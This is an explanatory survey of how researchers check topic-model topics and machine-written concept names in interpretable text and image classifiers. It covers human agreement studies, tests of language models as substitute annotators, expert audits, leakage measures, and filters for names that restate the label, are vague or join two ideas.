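Across topics, people generally agreed with one another more than with the topic model. On Wikipedia, LDA matched their ratings best and BERTopic worst, with negative correlations for several of its topics. On the bills, CTM matched them best. When people agree with one another but not with the model, the error is more likely to be in the model. For example, people's ratings for a BERTopic topic about animal breeds had an alpha of 0.72, but the topic's weight in an article about the Field Spaniel, a breed of dog, was only 0.34.

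The baseball topic also shows that seven texts can be too few to tell different names apart. Alpha was 0.98, but the three participants had called the topic "Former MLB players" (MLB is Major League Baseball), "Professional baseball facts and figures" and "American baseball league". All four baseball articles were about former players, so all three names led to the same ratings. The ratings would have differed for an article about a stadium.

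In ProxAnn, one of four participants named a topic about alcohol taxes "LEGAL INVOICE", but all four gave a bill on beer tax a 5 and a bill on Medicare drug coverage a 1. The participant who wrote "LEGAL INVOICE" was evidently applying the category they had in mind rather than the name they had written. Nobody in the study had to apply a name written by someone else, as people using a codebook must. High agreement is therefore good evidence that a topic has a recognisable subject, but weak evidence that any particular name conveys it.

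### Replacing one annotator with a language model

Hoyle and colleagues also had language models do the three steps. A model judge is a language model that applies names in place of a person. Each judge wrote a name from the same words and texts and rated the new texts against it. Ranking seven texts at once was too complex for a single prompt, so the judge compared them two at a time, in both orders. A statistical model then turned the 21 comparisons into a ranking. The researchers ran the whole sequence five times and averaged the results.

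They then used a test from Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The test removes one person at a time and compares how close that person's ratings and the model judge's ratings are to everyone else's. Suppose three people rate a text 5, 4 and 2, and the judge rates it 4. Removing the person who gave 2 leaves 5 and 4. The judge's root-mean-square error against those ratings is 0.71 and the removed person's is 2.55, so the judge is closer on this text. The advantage probability is the share of texts on which the judge is at least as close as the removed person, averaged over everyone removed.

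To pass, the judge has to do significantly better than at least half of the people, after an allowance for its lower cost. In ProxAnn the allowance was 0.1, so a judge could pass while doing slightly worse than a person. Each participant had rated only seven texts, too few for the test, so Hoyle and colleagues combined participants from different topics into three composite annotators per collection, each with 168 texts.

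The table gives advantage probabilities for three of the six judges. "Single texts" compares ratings or ranks for each text separately, and "whole topics" compares all seven texts in a topic together.

| | Wikipedia, fit | Wikipedia, rank | Bills, fit | Bills, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, single texts | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o mini, whole topics | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
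| Qwen 3 32B, single texts | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3 32B, whole topics | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, single texts | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, whole topics | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

GPT-4o mini passed in all eight cases on at least one of the study's two significance tests. Qwen 3 32B, an open model, failed on whole Wikipedia topics, and the small Llama model failed almost everywhere. The passes for whole topics are fragile. When the researchers combined participants differently, no judge passed on whole Wikipedia topics, even though the probabilities barely changed.

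Some of the failures on Wikipedia may come from names that are too specific. GPT-4o mini named the baseball topic "Major League Baseball Players and Achievements". It then rated Bobo Holloman, a less prominent player, 3.22, while every participant had rated him 5.

The judges were less useful for deciding which topics are good. Hoyle and colleagues scored each topic by how well its weights matched people's ratings or rankings, then checked whether a judge's answers put the topics in the same order. The correlations were between 0.22 and 0.31 for GPT-4o mini and between 0.21 and 0.48 for Qwen 2.5 72B, a larger open model. For NPMI, the word co-occurrence score, they were between −0.18 and 0.01. But a single person's answers also correlated weakly with those of the other participants, at 0.09 to 0.41, so a judge can do as well as one person and still rank topics poorly. Disagreement among several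 people is one of the clearest signs of a bad topic, and Hoyle and colleagues acknowledge that a substitute for a single annotator can't provide it.

The newer *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) avoids composite annotators. It repeatedly draws a few human answers for each text, replaces one with the model's answer, and measures how much agreement within the group changes. The model passes if disagreement rises by no more than about a tenth. For example, if people's alpha is 0.40, their disagreement is 0.60, so alpha with the model included may fall to about 0.34. In trials with 18 models on 20 datasets, which covered many kinds of annotation besides topics, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with the default prompt and in 95 with the best prompt for each model. Success depended mainly on the dataset, so a model that passed on Wikipedia topics needs a new test on restaurant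 reviews. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where agreement between people is at least 0.2, because below that there is hardly any shared judgment for the model to match. ProxAnn's education and federal-funds topics fall short of this threshold.

### Agreement on shallow categories

Judging categories by how well coders agree can favour shallow ones. Coders would agree almost perfectly on which speeches mention the word "tax", but much less on which ones portray taxation as theft, even if the researcher cares about the portrayal. Revising a codebook until coders agree can therefore replace an interesting category with one that is just easy to spot. *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research* (2020) notes that some qualitative researchers consider agreement checks unnecessary or inappropriate for their aims, but argues that the checks make an analysis more systematic and easier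 to communicate.

ProxAnn's design may add to this problem. Participants were told to give the answers they thought most other people would agree with, and they earned a $1.50 bonus if their rankings had a correlation above 0.75 with the others' average. This encourages careful work, but it also rewards the most obvious reading, and agreement might be lower among people who gave their own view. Popular choices can also be wrong. When Ying and colleagues tried letting workers choose a topic's name, the workers tended to prefer names specific to the post in front of them, even if the topic was much broader.

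The usual reply is that agreement is necessary but not sufficient. If coders can't agree on which speeches portray taxation as theft, other readers can learn little from a count of such speeches, however interesting the idea is. Showing that a category is worth measuring requires separate evidence. Ying and colleagues regard checks designed for the particular study as the best such evidence. In their example, research on press releases found that senators write more often about issues related to the committees they chair, as one would expect if the topics measure political priorities. Coders could agree closely on a topic that captured only routine phrases, and the topic could still fail a check like that.

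A definition can be sound even if coders disagree, because some texts support two reasonable readings. Omar and colleagues point out that in some studies, researchers want to capture these differences. This is a weaker defence of disagreement over the concept names in a classifier's explanation, because those names have to be clear to readers who had no part in writing them.

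## The expert audit of Text Bottleneck Models

GPT-4 writes the concept names in a Text Bottleneck Model and the instructions for applying them. Ludan and colleagues inspected the concepts, and most passed. They also had students apply some of the concepts to texts that GPT-4 had scored. The students' answers were close to GPT-4's on restaurant reviews but often differed on fake news.

### From a name to a set of rules

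Each concept has six parts. The table shows them for "Build Quality", a product-review concept that Ludan and colleagues included as an example in GPT-4's instructions.

| Part | Content | How it narrows the name |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Build Quality | Gives the general subject |
| Description | Craftsmanship, durability and construction, including materials and design | Brings in design, which some readers would have left out |
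| Question | What the review says about the product's build quality | Limits the concept to the reviewer's claims, whatever the product is really like |
| Permitted answers | Positive, negative, uncertain, not applicable | Rules out "fairly good" and other degrees |
| Answer guide | Positive for "sturdy" or "durable", negative for "flimsy" or "cheap materials", uncertain for vague or mixed reviews, not applicable if the review doesn't mention it | Decides the borderline cases |
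| Scores | +1, −1, 0 and 0 | Turns the answer into a number |

If a reviewer calls a kettle sturdy but complains about its flimsy plastic lid, one reader given only the concept's name might answer "positive" and another "negative". Under the guide, the answer is "uncertain" because the review is mixed. The kettle then scores 0, the same as a product whose reviewer never mentions how it is made.

The rules still leave room for judgment. In one worked example for GPT-4, a product arrives in sturdy packaging and has print flaws that hardly affect its use. The sample answer excludes the packaging, because it isn't part of the product, and counts the flaws as poor build quality. Another reader might have considered the flaws too minor to matter. In a second example, the customer complains only that the product worked badly and that the advertising was deceptive. The sample answer is "uncertain",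 although "not applicable" fits at least as well. Both answers score 0, so the choice doesn't affect the classifier, but it does affect a test that compares answers word for word.

GPT-4 also revises each draft concept, guided by examples of common faults. One example replaces the leading question "Is the product expensive?" with a neutral one about how the reviewer describes the cost. Another removes the answer "somewhat positive" because it overlaps with "positive". Codebook authors would make similar changes, but usually after seeing where coders disagreed, whereas GPT-4 has only its own draft to work from.

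The program then retrains the classifier with the new concept and keeps the concept if predictions on 100 training texts improve by more than a set margin. It repeats this process 30 times. The prompt to GPT-4 includes the existing concepts and an instruction to avoid duplicates, but the program uses only accuracy to decide whether to keep a concept.

### Five questions about each concept

Three of the paper's authors inspected the concepts for six datasets. They judged five aspects of each concept and settled disagreements by majority vote.

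| Aspect | What counts as a problem | Average share of concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | The concept repeats others already on the list | 25% |
| Leakage | The concept gives away the label that the classifier should predict | 15% |
| Difficulty | The concept's question is harder to answer than the original task | 9% |
| Objectivity | The answer is subjective | 6% |
| Relevance | The concept has nothing to do with the task | 1% |

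Leakage means that a concept's name restates the label, which programs can also check for. Difficulty matters because a concept bottleneck is supposed to break a hard decision into easier ones. The annotators rated each question as easier than the task, about as hard, or harder. In their rating guide, a question about as hard as the task is also a problem, but in the caption to the published results only a harder one is, so it is unclear which rule produced the 9%.

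The averages combine datasets with very different problem rates. Concepts for judging the mood of lines of poetry had high problem rates on almost every aspect except relevance, while those for hate speech were mainly redundant. Since no dataset had more than 30 concepts, a single concept could change a dataset's rate by three percentage points or more.

None of the five aspects covers whether a reader would understand the name on its own. The annotators also had to consider the concept's question, so a vague name could pass if the rest of the entry made its meaning clear. The rating guide doesn't mention compound names either.

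Neither the paper nor its appendices report how often the three annotators agreed, and a majority vote can hide a lot of disagreement about rare problems. Suppose each annotator considers 6% of concepts subjective, and they all pick the same ones. The majority rate is then 6%. Now suppose each annotator picks 15% of the concepts at random. The chance that at least two of them pick the same concept is

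3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³ = 0.061

The published majority rate of 6% is compatible with both cases, although kappa would be 1 in the first and about 0 in the second. In the second case, at least one annotator would have objected to 39% of the concepts.

Authors make useful annotators for redundancy and leakage because they know the tasks well. But they also had an interest in the outcome, and after working together on the method they may share an understanding of its terms that outsiders lack. That shared understanding is most likely to affect the objectivity ratings, because an annotator rating objectivity is predicting whether other people would give the same answers.

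Such predictions are hard to make by inspection, because annotators can agree well on concepts that sound subjective. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which collects published agreement figures for many concepts, reports a kappa of 0.72 for trained annotators deciding whom a dark-humour meme is aimed at. It also lists 0.88 for personal self-disclosure in forum posts and 0.19 for "originality of premise". In *What are They Thinking?* (2026), four annotators working from written definitions reached a Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two annotators) of 0.75 on both "envy" and "ambition", which might also seem too subjective to pass. They labelled 397 texts for ambition and 500 for envy, and could mark uncertain cases as borderline. The project's texts were generated to illustrate the concepts, so they may have been easier to judge than ordinary writing.

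### Students apply the concepts

For the second test, Ludan and colleagues asked people to answer the concept questions in place of GPT-4. These were volunteers from a 98-student graduate course in artificial intelligence, though the paper calls them crowd workers. They received extra credit worth 1% of the course grade for an hour's work. They chose from the same answers as GPT-4, plus "None of the above".

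The students' majority answer counted as correct, and a concept's exact-match score is the share of texts on which GPT-4 gave that answer. The correlation compares the numerical scores, so if GPT-4 confuses "uncertain" with "not applicable", the exact-match score falls but the correlation usually doesn't change.

| | Restaurant reviews | Fake news |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, median concept | 0.814 | 0.317 |
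| Correlation, average | 0.759 | 0.305 |
| Exact match, median concept | 0.893 | 0.549 |
| Exact match, average | 0.824 | 0.571 |

On restaurant reviews, the averages are below the medians because some concepts did much worse than the rest. The high correlations suggest that GPT-4 applied most of the restaurant concepts much as the students did. Exact match is weaker evidence of this because it isn't corrected for chance. A program that always gave the most common answer could get a high exact-match score, but its answers would never vary, so they couldn't correlate with the students' answers.

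The low figures for fake news are harder to interpret because the paper doesn't report how much the students agreed with one another. When no answer had a clear majority, Ludan and colleagues recorded "uncertain" as the correct answer. If GPT-4 answered "misleading", that counted as a mismatch, even if a third of the students had said the same. GPT-4 may have been wrong, or the students may have had no shared answer for it to match. Disagreement among the students probably explains some of the low figures, since average kappa between two people was below 0.5 when Wang and colleagues later had people apply Text Bottleneck concepts from other datasets.

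The figures are also for a 2023 GPT-4 model. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the text coding from 14 political science papers with 13 language models and three human coders. Recent models agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another, and the disagreements were concentrated on texts that people also disagreed about. Crowd workers did substantially worse than the recent models. Repeating the 2023 test would therefore probably show better agreement on concepts that people can apply, especially if trained coders replaced the volunteers.

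In the same study, clarifying a vague codebook also reduced disagreement among people and among the more capable models. But disagreement about some concepts has causes other than wording.

### Concepts that the text cannot settle

Ludan and colleagues attribute most of the low agreement on fake news to concepts that are hard to measure, such as "Fact Checking". This concept is clearly relevant to fake news, and it is objective in the sense that a claim either passes a fact check or doesn't, but a reader can't tell which from the article alone.

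Other concepts for the same task have this problem. "Misleading Information" covers factual errors, and "unverified sources" includes sources with a history of inaccuracy. One sample article reports that third-quarter profit at Wells Fargo, an American bank, rose 2% to $6 billion. The dataset labels it fake, but nothing in its wording shows that the figure is wrong, so a reader would have to look up the bank's results. Another concept, "biased language", is different because the evidence is in the article, even if people disagree about what counts as bias.

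The question attached to a name can make the concept even less clear. For "Misleading Information in the Title", GPT-4 has to identify what the title says about the accuracy of the information. Few headlines include any comment on their own accuracy, so someone who takes the question literally will answer "uncertain" or "not applicable", but someone guided by the name will try to judge whether the headline is false.

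For a concept like "Fact Checking", the justified answer is nearly always "uncertain", which scores 0. If GPT-4 always gave that answer, every article would get the same score and the concept could not improve the predictions, so the program would reject it. Such a concept is therefore likely to get onto the list only if GPT-4 gives answers that the evidence doesn't support. It might base them on the article's style or on information from its training about the events.

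Those reactions can still be useful for prediction. The fake-news classifier was right about 75.5% of the test articles, even though its concept scores had little correlation with people's. GPT-4 was more accurate, at 84.2%, when it worked directly from ten labelled examples, but the classifier's scores evidently contained some information about which articles were fake. The concept names may not describe that information, however. Nobody checked the articles' facts, but a reader who sees a low score for "Fact Checking" will assume that the article failed a check.

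An annotator could reasonably have approved "Fact Checking" as relevant and objective. The difficulty rating comes closest to detecting the problem, since checking an article's claims may be as hard as deciding whether it is fake. The paper doesn't report how the annotators rated this concept, and the published rates are averages over six datasets, so the two tests can't be compared for individual concepts. Still, the annotators found very few irrelevant or subjective concepts overall, while the typical fake-news concept had a correlation of only about 0.3 with people's answers. Expert approval is therefore weak evidence that people and a model will apply a name the same way.

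The audit would be more useful if it also checked whether someone could answer the concept's question from the text alone. When the text lacks the answer, giving the model web access would solve the problem for some names, such as those that depend on a bank's profits. But the score would then depend on sources outside the article, and readers would need those sources to verify the score.

### Selecting concepts that a classifier can detect

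*Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) presents CT-CBM, a method that selects concepts partly by how easy they are to detect. It gives each candidate concept an identifiability score, which measures how well a simple rule can detect the concept in a text's embedding, the numbers an existing classifier uses to represent the text.

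1. Gemma-2-9B, a small language model from Google, lists the main topics of each text.
2. The program groups similar topics, such as "demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature". Gemma names each group after seeing the 15 topics nearest its centre, in this case "supernatural entities". These groups are the candidate concepts.
3. For each concept, the program subtracts the average embedding of the texts without it from the average embedding of the texts with it. The result is a direction along which texts with the concept tend to lie further.
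4. It measures how far each text in a separate set lies along this direction, and predicts that the texts above the median have the concept.
5. It compares these predictions with the concept labels using F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The program multiplies identifiability by importance, a measure of how much the existing classifier's decisions depend on the concept. It then picks high-scoring concepts from different groups of concepts that tend to occur in the same texts. It starts with enough of them to cover at least 99% of the training texts. Because there is no minimum identifiability score, a concept that is hard to detect can still be selected if it is important enough or if few concepts in its group score higher.

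Because step 4 uses the median, the rule marks about half of the texts, however rare the concept is. If a concept is present in 100 of 1,000 texts, the rule marks 500. Even if these include all 100 correct ones, precision is only 0.2 and F1 is 0.33. If a concept is present in 500 texts, about 250 of the 500 texts marked using a random direction would be correct, which gives an F1 of 0.5. Very common concepts can therefore outscore rare ones that the classifier detects perfectly, so the score tends to favour broad names over specific ones.

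Bhan and colleagues tested what identifiability contributes by leaving it out of the ranking. The table shows the finished classifier's F1 for detecting its concepts, as a percentage. The concepts came from C3M, an earlier method, and the labels came from Gemma.

| | News topics | Encyclopedia topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| With identifiability | 74.5 | 92.9 | 84.5 |
| Without identifiability | 72.5 | 91.4 | 76.4 |

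The gain is substantial only for film genres, and the other two differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. When Bhan and colleagues replaced the importance scores with random ones and repeated the training ten times, F1 on news topics had a standard deviation of 4.3 points. The source of the concepts made a larger difference. With the concepts and labels that CT-CBM derives from its own topic lists, F1 on news topics was 52.1.

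Bhan and colleagues report no human evaluation of the names or the labels. Identifiability measures whether one model can reproduce another model's labels, so it might not reveal a problem with a concept like "Fact Checking". If Gemma labelled confidently written articles as fact-checked, the classifier could learn to detect confident writing and get a high score.

Some of the names are hard to interpret, such as the news concepts "Acronyms and initials" and "Instances of accountability or public discourse". In one demonstration, replacing the word "stock" with "man" changed the predicted topic of a news item from business to sport. The active concept switched from "Financial terms related to money" to "Acronyms/initials", although "man" is neither an acronym nor an initial. Bhan and colleagues present this as a way to see what the classifier misunderstood. But the name may be wrong for the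 concept, and distinguishing these explanations would require checking the name against more texts.

### Checks on concept names in 2026

Checking concepts is difficult partly because very few real datasets include concept labels. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) note this in *Measuring What Matters* and generate artificial datasets instead. Researchers can use these to test whether a classifier detects the right concepts under controlled conditions, but such tests don't replace asking people about names that a language model wrote for real texts.

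*Gated Concept Adapters* also uses language models for the check. Its classifier learns unnamed concepts, and a language model later proposes names based on typical phrases and example texts. Another model, Qwen, acts as a referee, and a separate audit examines whether the displayed evidence supports each name. Some names were too broad, only partly supported or misleading. Others described the wrong end of a scale. An example would be naming a concept after angry comments when it scores high for calm ones. The paper lists broader human audits as future work.

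It also tests whether the classifier uses its concepts. For comments that the classifier correctly identified as toxic, removing the concepts that contributed most to the decision lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 0.35 on average. Removing the same number of random concepts lowered it by only 0.003. This is good evidence that the concepts affect the predictions, but the result would be the same whatever the concepts were called.

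In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments to test whether concepts help people make better decisions. In the first, 363 participants judged whether emails were fraudulent. Some worked alone, some saw a classifier's verdict, and some also saw six concepts, including "time pressure" and "operational tone". In one version, participants could correct the concepts and see how the verdict changed. The researchers had reworded some concept names to make them less ambiguous, but still considered the concepts partly subjective. In the second experiment, 342 participants distinguished two species of sparrow using visible features such as "striped chest".

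| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without help | 76% | 73% |
| Accuracy with the verdict only | 81% | 79% |
| Accuracy with concepts that people could correct | 83% | 83% |
| How often people changed a wrong concept value | 22% | 33% |
| How often people changed a right concept value | 9% | 5% |

People were better at spotting wrong concept values for sparrows than for emails. Corrections also seemed to help more with sparrows, where participants were right 88% of the time when they had changed at least one concept and 79% when they had changed none. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts should be easy to understand and as objective as possible. The results fit that advice, but the experiments also differed in other ways. Most people have more experience with suspicious emails than with sparrows, so they may have needed the concepts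 less, however clear the names were.

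## Filters for names that restate the label, say too little or join two ideas

Bogani and colleagues could reword ambiguous names by hand because their email classifier had only six concepts. Image classifiers can have thousands of concepts, often all written by a language model, so developers use programs to discard bad names. Most of the filters below come from image classification, but many check only a name's wording and could also work for text classifiers.

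### Searching for the class name

A name that restates the label often contains the class name, so the simplest filter searches for class names. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) uses such a filter in LaBo, an image classifier whose concepts come from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class, and a smaller model splits them into short phrases. LaBo then searches every phrase for every class name and replaces any it finds with a broader word. In a set of flower pictures, "leaves of the orange dahlia are long and narrow" becomes "leaves of the flower are long and narrow". LaBo also deletes phrases that contain all the words of a class name in a different order, such as "a cake made of carrot" for the class "carrot cake".

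Paraphrases of the label pass this search. LaBo's three highest-weighted concepts for the tiger lily include "scientific name is lilium columbianum", which shares no word with "tiger lily" but is another name for a flower. In text classification, a search for "sports" would delete "mention of athlete or sports team", which Wang and colleagues found nearly duplicated the label of sports news. But "mention of athlete or team" would pass and fire on much the same articles. In a classifier that predicts star ratings, the classes are numbers, so the search would miss "Overall positive review".

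Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, describe an image classifier that narrows down the answer in steps, for example by first separating animals from vehicles. Their program deletes any phrase that contains a class name. This is stricter than rewording the phrase, but paraphrases of the class name still pass. A search that ignores word boundaries would also delete good names such as "delicate whiskers", because "delicate" contains "cat".

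*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) deletes phrases that share a word with the class name unless they contain a visual attribute, such as a colour or body part. For the class "red fox", this exception would keep the useful concept "red fur", but also "fox tail", which reveals the class.

### Comparing meanings

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compare names by meaning instead of spelling. Their program converts each concept name and class name into embeddings with two text encoders, a sentence encoder and the one from CLIP, an OpenAI model that represents pictures and text in the same numerical space. For each encoder, the program calculates the cosine similarity between the concept and class embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and around 0 if they are unrelated. It then combines the two similarities and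 deletes a concept if the result exceeds 0.85 for any class name.

For CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, GPT-3 produced 177 concepts. The similarity filter deleted ten of them, including these six.

| Deleted name | Closest class | Contains the class name? | Restates the class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cat | cat | yes | yes |
| car | automobile | no | yes |
| a plane | airplane | no | yes |
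| vehicle | automobile | no | no, trucks are vehicles too |
| animal | dog | no | no, it fits six of the ten classes |
| truck driver | truck | yes | no, it is a person often seen near trucks |

The filter therefore catches synonyms that a string search would miss, but it also deletes names that are merely related to a class, because embeddings place related words close together even when their meanings differ. Without any filters, the three concepts with the largest weights for "automobile" were "cars", "car" and "a car". With all the filters on, the two with the largest weights were four wheels and a steering wheel.

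It also misses some names. In the version for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the concept "a poodle" remained even though the classes include "toy poodle" and "miniature poodle". For CIFAR-10, GPT-3 proposed "feline features (e.g., whiskers, ears)", whose first word restates "cat". The program deleted this name only because it was longer than 30 characters.

Accuracy gives little guidance on where to set the cut-off. Turning off the class-name filter raised accuracy from 86.26% to 86.74% on CIFAR-10 and from 71.89% to 71.93% on ImageNet. Allowing class names in LaBo's concepts raised it by only 0.03 to 1.8 percentage points on five datasets. The remaining concepts evidently carry almost as much information about the classes. Removing names that restate the label therefore lowers accuracy only slightly, but a developer who looks only at accuracy won't notice if the filter fails.

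Oikarinen and colleagues chose their cut-offs mainly by trial and error. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) keeps the 0.85 cut-off, while *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses 0.9 with an encoder trained on medical images. *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) makes the class-name filter optional. The same cut-off can be strict with one encoder and lenient with another, so it needs rechecking whenever the encoder changes.

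Many systems also compare concepts with one another to remove duplicates. Label-free models delete a concept if its similarity to one already on the list exceeds 0.9, which removed "the ocean" because the list contained "the sea". Wang and Paschke use the same threshold, but they don't compare concept embeddings with class-name embeddings, so "car" could pass as a concept for "automobile".

### Label information under an innocent name

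Ludan and colleagues use "leakage" for concepts that give away the label, which they found in 15% of cases. Other researchers use the word when a concept's scores contain information about the label that the concept's name doesn't describe. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, illustrate this with a classifier that predicts whether a face is male. Its score for "young" also depends on the name of a basketball team in the picture, which helps it predict "male". No filter on wording could detect this, because nothing is wrong with the name "young". The "Fact Checking" scores in the fake-news classifier may have a similar problem if they mostly reflect an article's style.

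Debole and colleagues test for this by checking whether a classifier's concept scores predict the label better than the true concept values do.

1. They sort the k concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, starting with the weakest.
2. They take the first ℓ concepts and train two simple linear classifiers to predict the label. One uses the true concept values and the other uses the scores from the concept bottleneck.
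3. They subtract the F1 of the classifier with true values from the F1 of the classifier with scores. The result is gap_ℓ.
4. They repeat this for every ℓ from 1 to k, count negative gaps as zero, and combine the results:

LEAK = (1 / (k × Z)) × Σ max(gap_ℓ, 0)

Z is 1 minus the average F1 with true values, which makes the maximum score 1. Suppose F1 with true values is 0.2 for the first of three concepts, 0.5 for the first two and 0.8 for all three. With the bottleneck's scores, F1 is 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75. The gaps are 0.4, 0.2 and −0.05, and the negative gap counts as 0. Z is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so LEAK = (0.4 + 0.2 + 0) / (3 × 0.5) = 0.4. Most of this comes from the first concept, because its bottleneck scores predict the label fairly well even though its true values predict it poorly.

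Five classifiers were tested on computer-generated shapes, celebrity faces and birds. All five used the same concept names, taken from the datasets, so differences in wording can't explain the results.

| Classifier | Source of concept values in training | Shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | people | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| LaBo | CLIP | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
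| Label-free | CLIP | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | Grounding DINO, an object detector | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Simple baseline | LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Leakage depended heavily on the dataset, and even training on human labels didn't prevent it. On the shapes dataset, the label-free model predicted the label with an F1 of 0.96, although CLIP's concept annotations had average precision and recall of only about 0.3. A low LEAK value doesn't necessarily mean that a model works well. VLG-CBM had the lowest value on the shapes dataset, but its label predictions there were close to random.

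The test also compares graded scores with yes-or-no values. A score for "big lips" can reflect how big they are, so part of a gap may come from real differences in the named property. A bigger obstacle for text is that few datasets have the true concept values the test requires. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures leakage on the text collections AGNews and DBpedia, using concept labels from Bhan and colleagues. A language model generated those labels, so errors in them could look like leakage or hide it.

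Wang and Paschke test concept names without concept labels by replacing them with random phrases of one to five dictionary words and retraining the classifier. With 60 concepts on CIFAR-10, a standard bottleneck's accuracy was 89.20% with random phrases and 90.93% with LaBo's real concepts. These classifiers score a concept by comparing its embedding with the image's, so even arbitrary phrases produce different scores for different images. Sixty such scores contain enough information to separate ten classes. The real concepts helped more on 200 bird species, where accuracy was 65.13%, compared with 52.23% for random phrases.

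The CIFAR-10 result shows that high accuracy is almost no evidence that the names are meaningful. It doesn't show that LaBo makes no use of its real concepts' meaning, since a classifier could use that meaning and still be able to classify images accurately without it. The test is also less suited to Text Bottleneck Models, where GPT-4 answers a question about each concept and would probably answer "not applicable" for a random phrase.

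### Rating how specific a name is

Simple rules for filtering out vague names work poorly. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* deletes phrases that contain generic words such as "animal", "object" or "scene", but no list can cover every vague expression. One of LaBo's top three concepts for "airplane" is "amazing". Length limits can make the problem worse, because specific names tend to be longer. The 30-character limit in label-free models removes "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" but would allow "amazing".

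A language model can instead rate a name against a written rubric. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) do this in *SAEVerbalizer* for features from sparse autoencoders, networks that break down a language model's internal activity into many separate features. They needed good names to train a model to name such features, but many of the machine-written names on Neuronpedia, an online collection of features, were poor. They therefore had Qwen3-30B, an open language model, compare each name with up to 12 passages on which the feature activates strongly and rate how specific the name is.

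The right-hand column gives invented names for a feature that fires on complaints about waiting for a table.

| Score | Meaning in the rubric | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Precise and nearly complete | "complaints about waiting for a table" |
| 4 | Clear but slightly too broad | "complaints about waiting" |
| 3 | Useful but moderately broad | "complaints about service" |
| 2 | Vague umbrella label | "customer experience" |
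| 1 | Unrelated list, grab bag or unusably broad label | "tables, weather, prices" |

Names such as "sentence endings" can score at most 2 unless the marked words share a more concrete role that the name states. The model also rates how consistent the passages are and classifies each one as matching the name or not. In the first round, a name needs at least 3 on both ratings and must match at least 75% of the passages. In the second round, which uses up to eight passages, it needs at least 4 on both ratings and must match at least 87.5% of them (seven out of eight).

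Under the rubric, the model rates how precisely a name describes a particular feature, not how specific the name is on its own. "Complaints about service" gets a 3 in the example, but would deserve a 5 for a feature that fires on every kind of service complaint. "Complaints about waiting for a table on Sunday" is the most specific name, but would describe either feature poorly. The ratings are therefore more useful for checking a name, but they can't be compared with people's ratings of names shown without the texts.

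Meng and colleagues did only limited human checks. Before building the filter, they inspected 200 random features from one sparse autoencoder. They found no coherent pattern in 155, and the Neuronpedia name was accurate for only 23 of the other 45. After filtering, they inspected 50 of the names that passed, along with their passages, and found them generally consistent. This suggests the filter removes many bad names, but even if all 50 were correct, an error rate of up to about 6% would be plausible. They report no human ratings on the five-point scale, so it is unknown whether readers would find a name rated 2 vaguer than one rated 4. They also report no inspection of the rejected names, which would be needed to estimate how many good names the filter removes.

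Their final evaluation is also less strict about vague names than the filter. Qwen checks whether a newly generated name agrees with the one from Neuronpedia, and its instructions count a broader or narrower name as agreement, so "customer experience" could match "complaints about waiting for a table". The best version of their model reached 56.1% agreement on a broad sample of features with top-rated names, but some of the matching names may be broader than the originals.

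### Names that join two ideas

Survey designers have long warned against double-barrelled questions, such as "Are you satisfied with your pay and working hours?" Someone who likes the pay but not the hours can't answer accurately, and a researcher can't tell what a "no" refers to. The usual remedy is to ask two questions. A concept name that joins two ideas causes the same problem, and annotators also have to decide whether "and" means both ideas must be present or either is enough.

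Suppose 30 of 100 texts contain idea A, 20 contain idea B, and 10 contain both. An annotator who reads the name "A and B" strictly marks only the 10 texts that contain both ideas. Another reads it loosely and marks all 40 texts that contain at least one (30 + 20 − 10).

| | Loose reader marks it | Loose reader does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reader marks it | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Strict reader does not | 30 | 60 | 90 |
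| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

They agree on 10 + 60 = 70 texts. Chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.58, so

κ = (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.29

Both annotators recognise A and B correctly. If the researcher split the name in two, the annotators would agree on every text, and kappa would be 1 for both names.

The drop in agreement depends on how often the ideas occur together. If A and B were each present in 20 texts and both were present in 18, the strict reader would mark 18 texts and the loose reader 22, and kappa would be 0.88. Two loose readers would agree perfectly in either case. A high kappa therefore doesn't rule out a compound name, and a name that readers agreed on in one collection may cause disagreement in another where the ideas occur separately.

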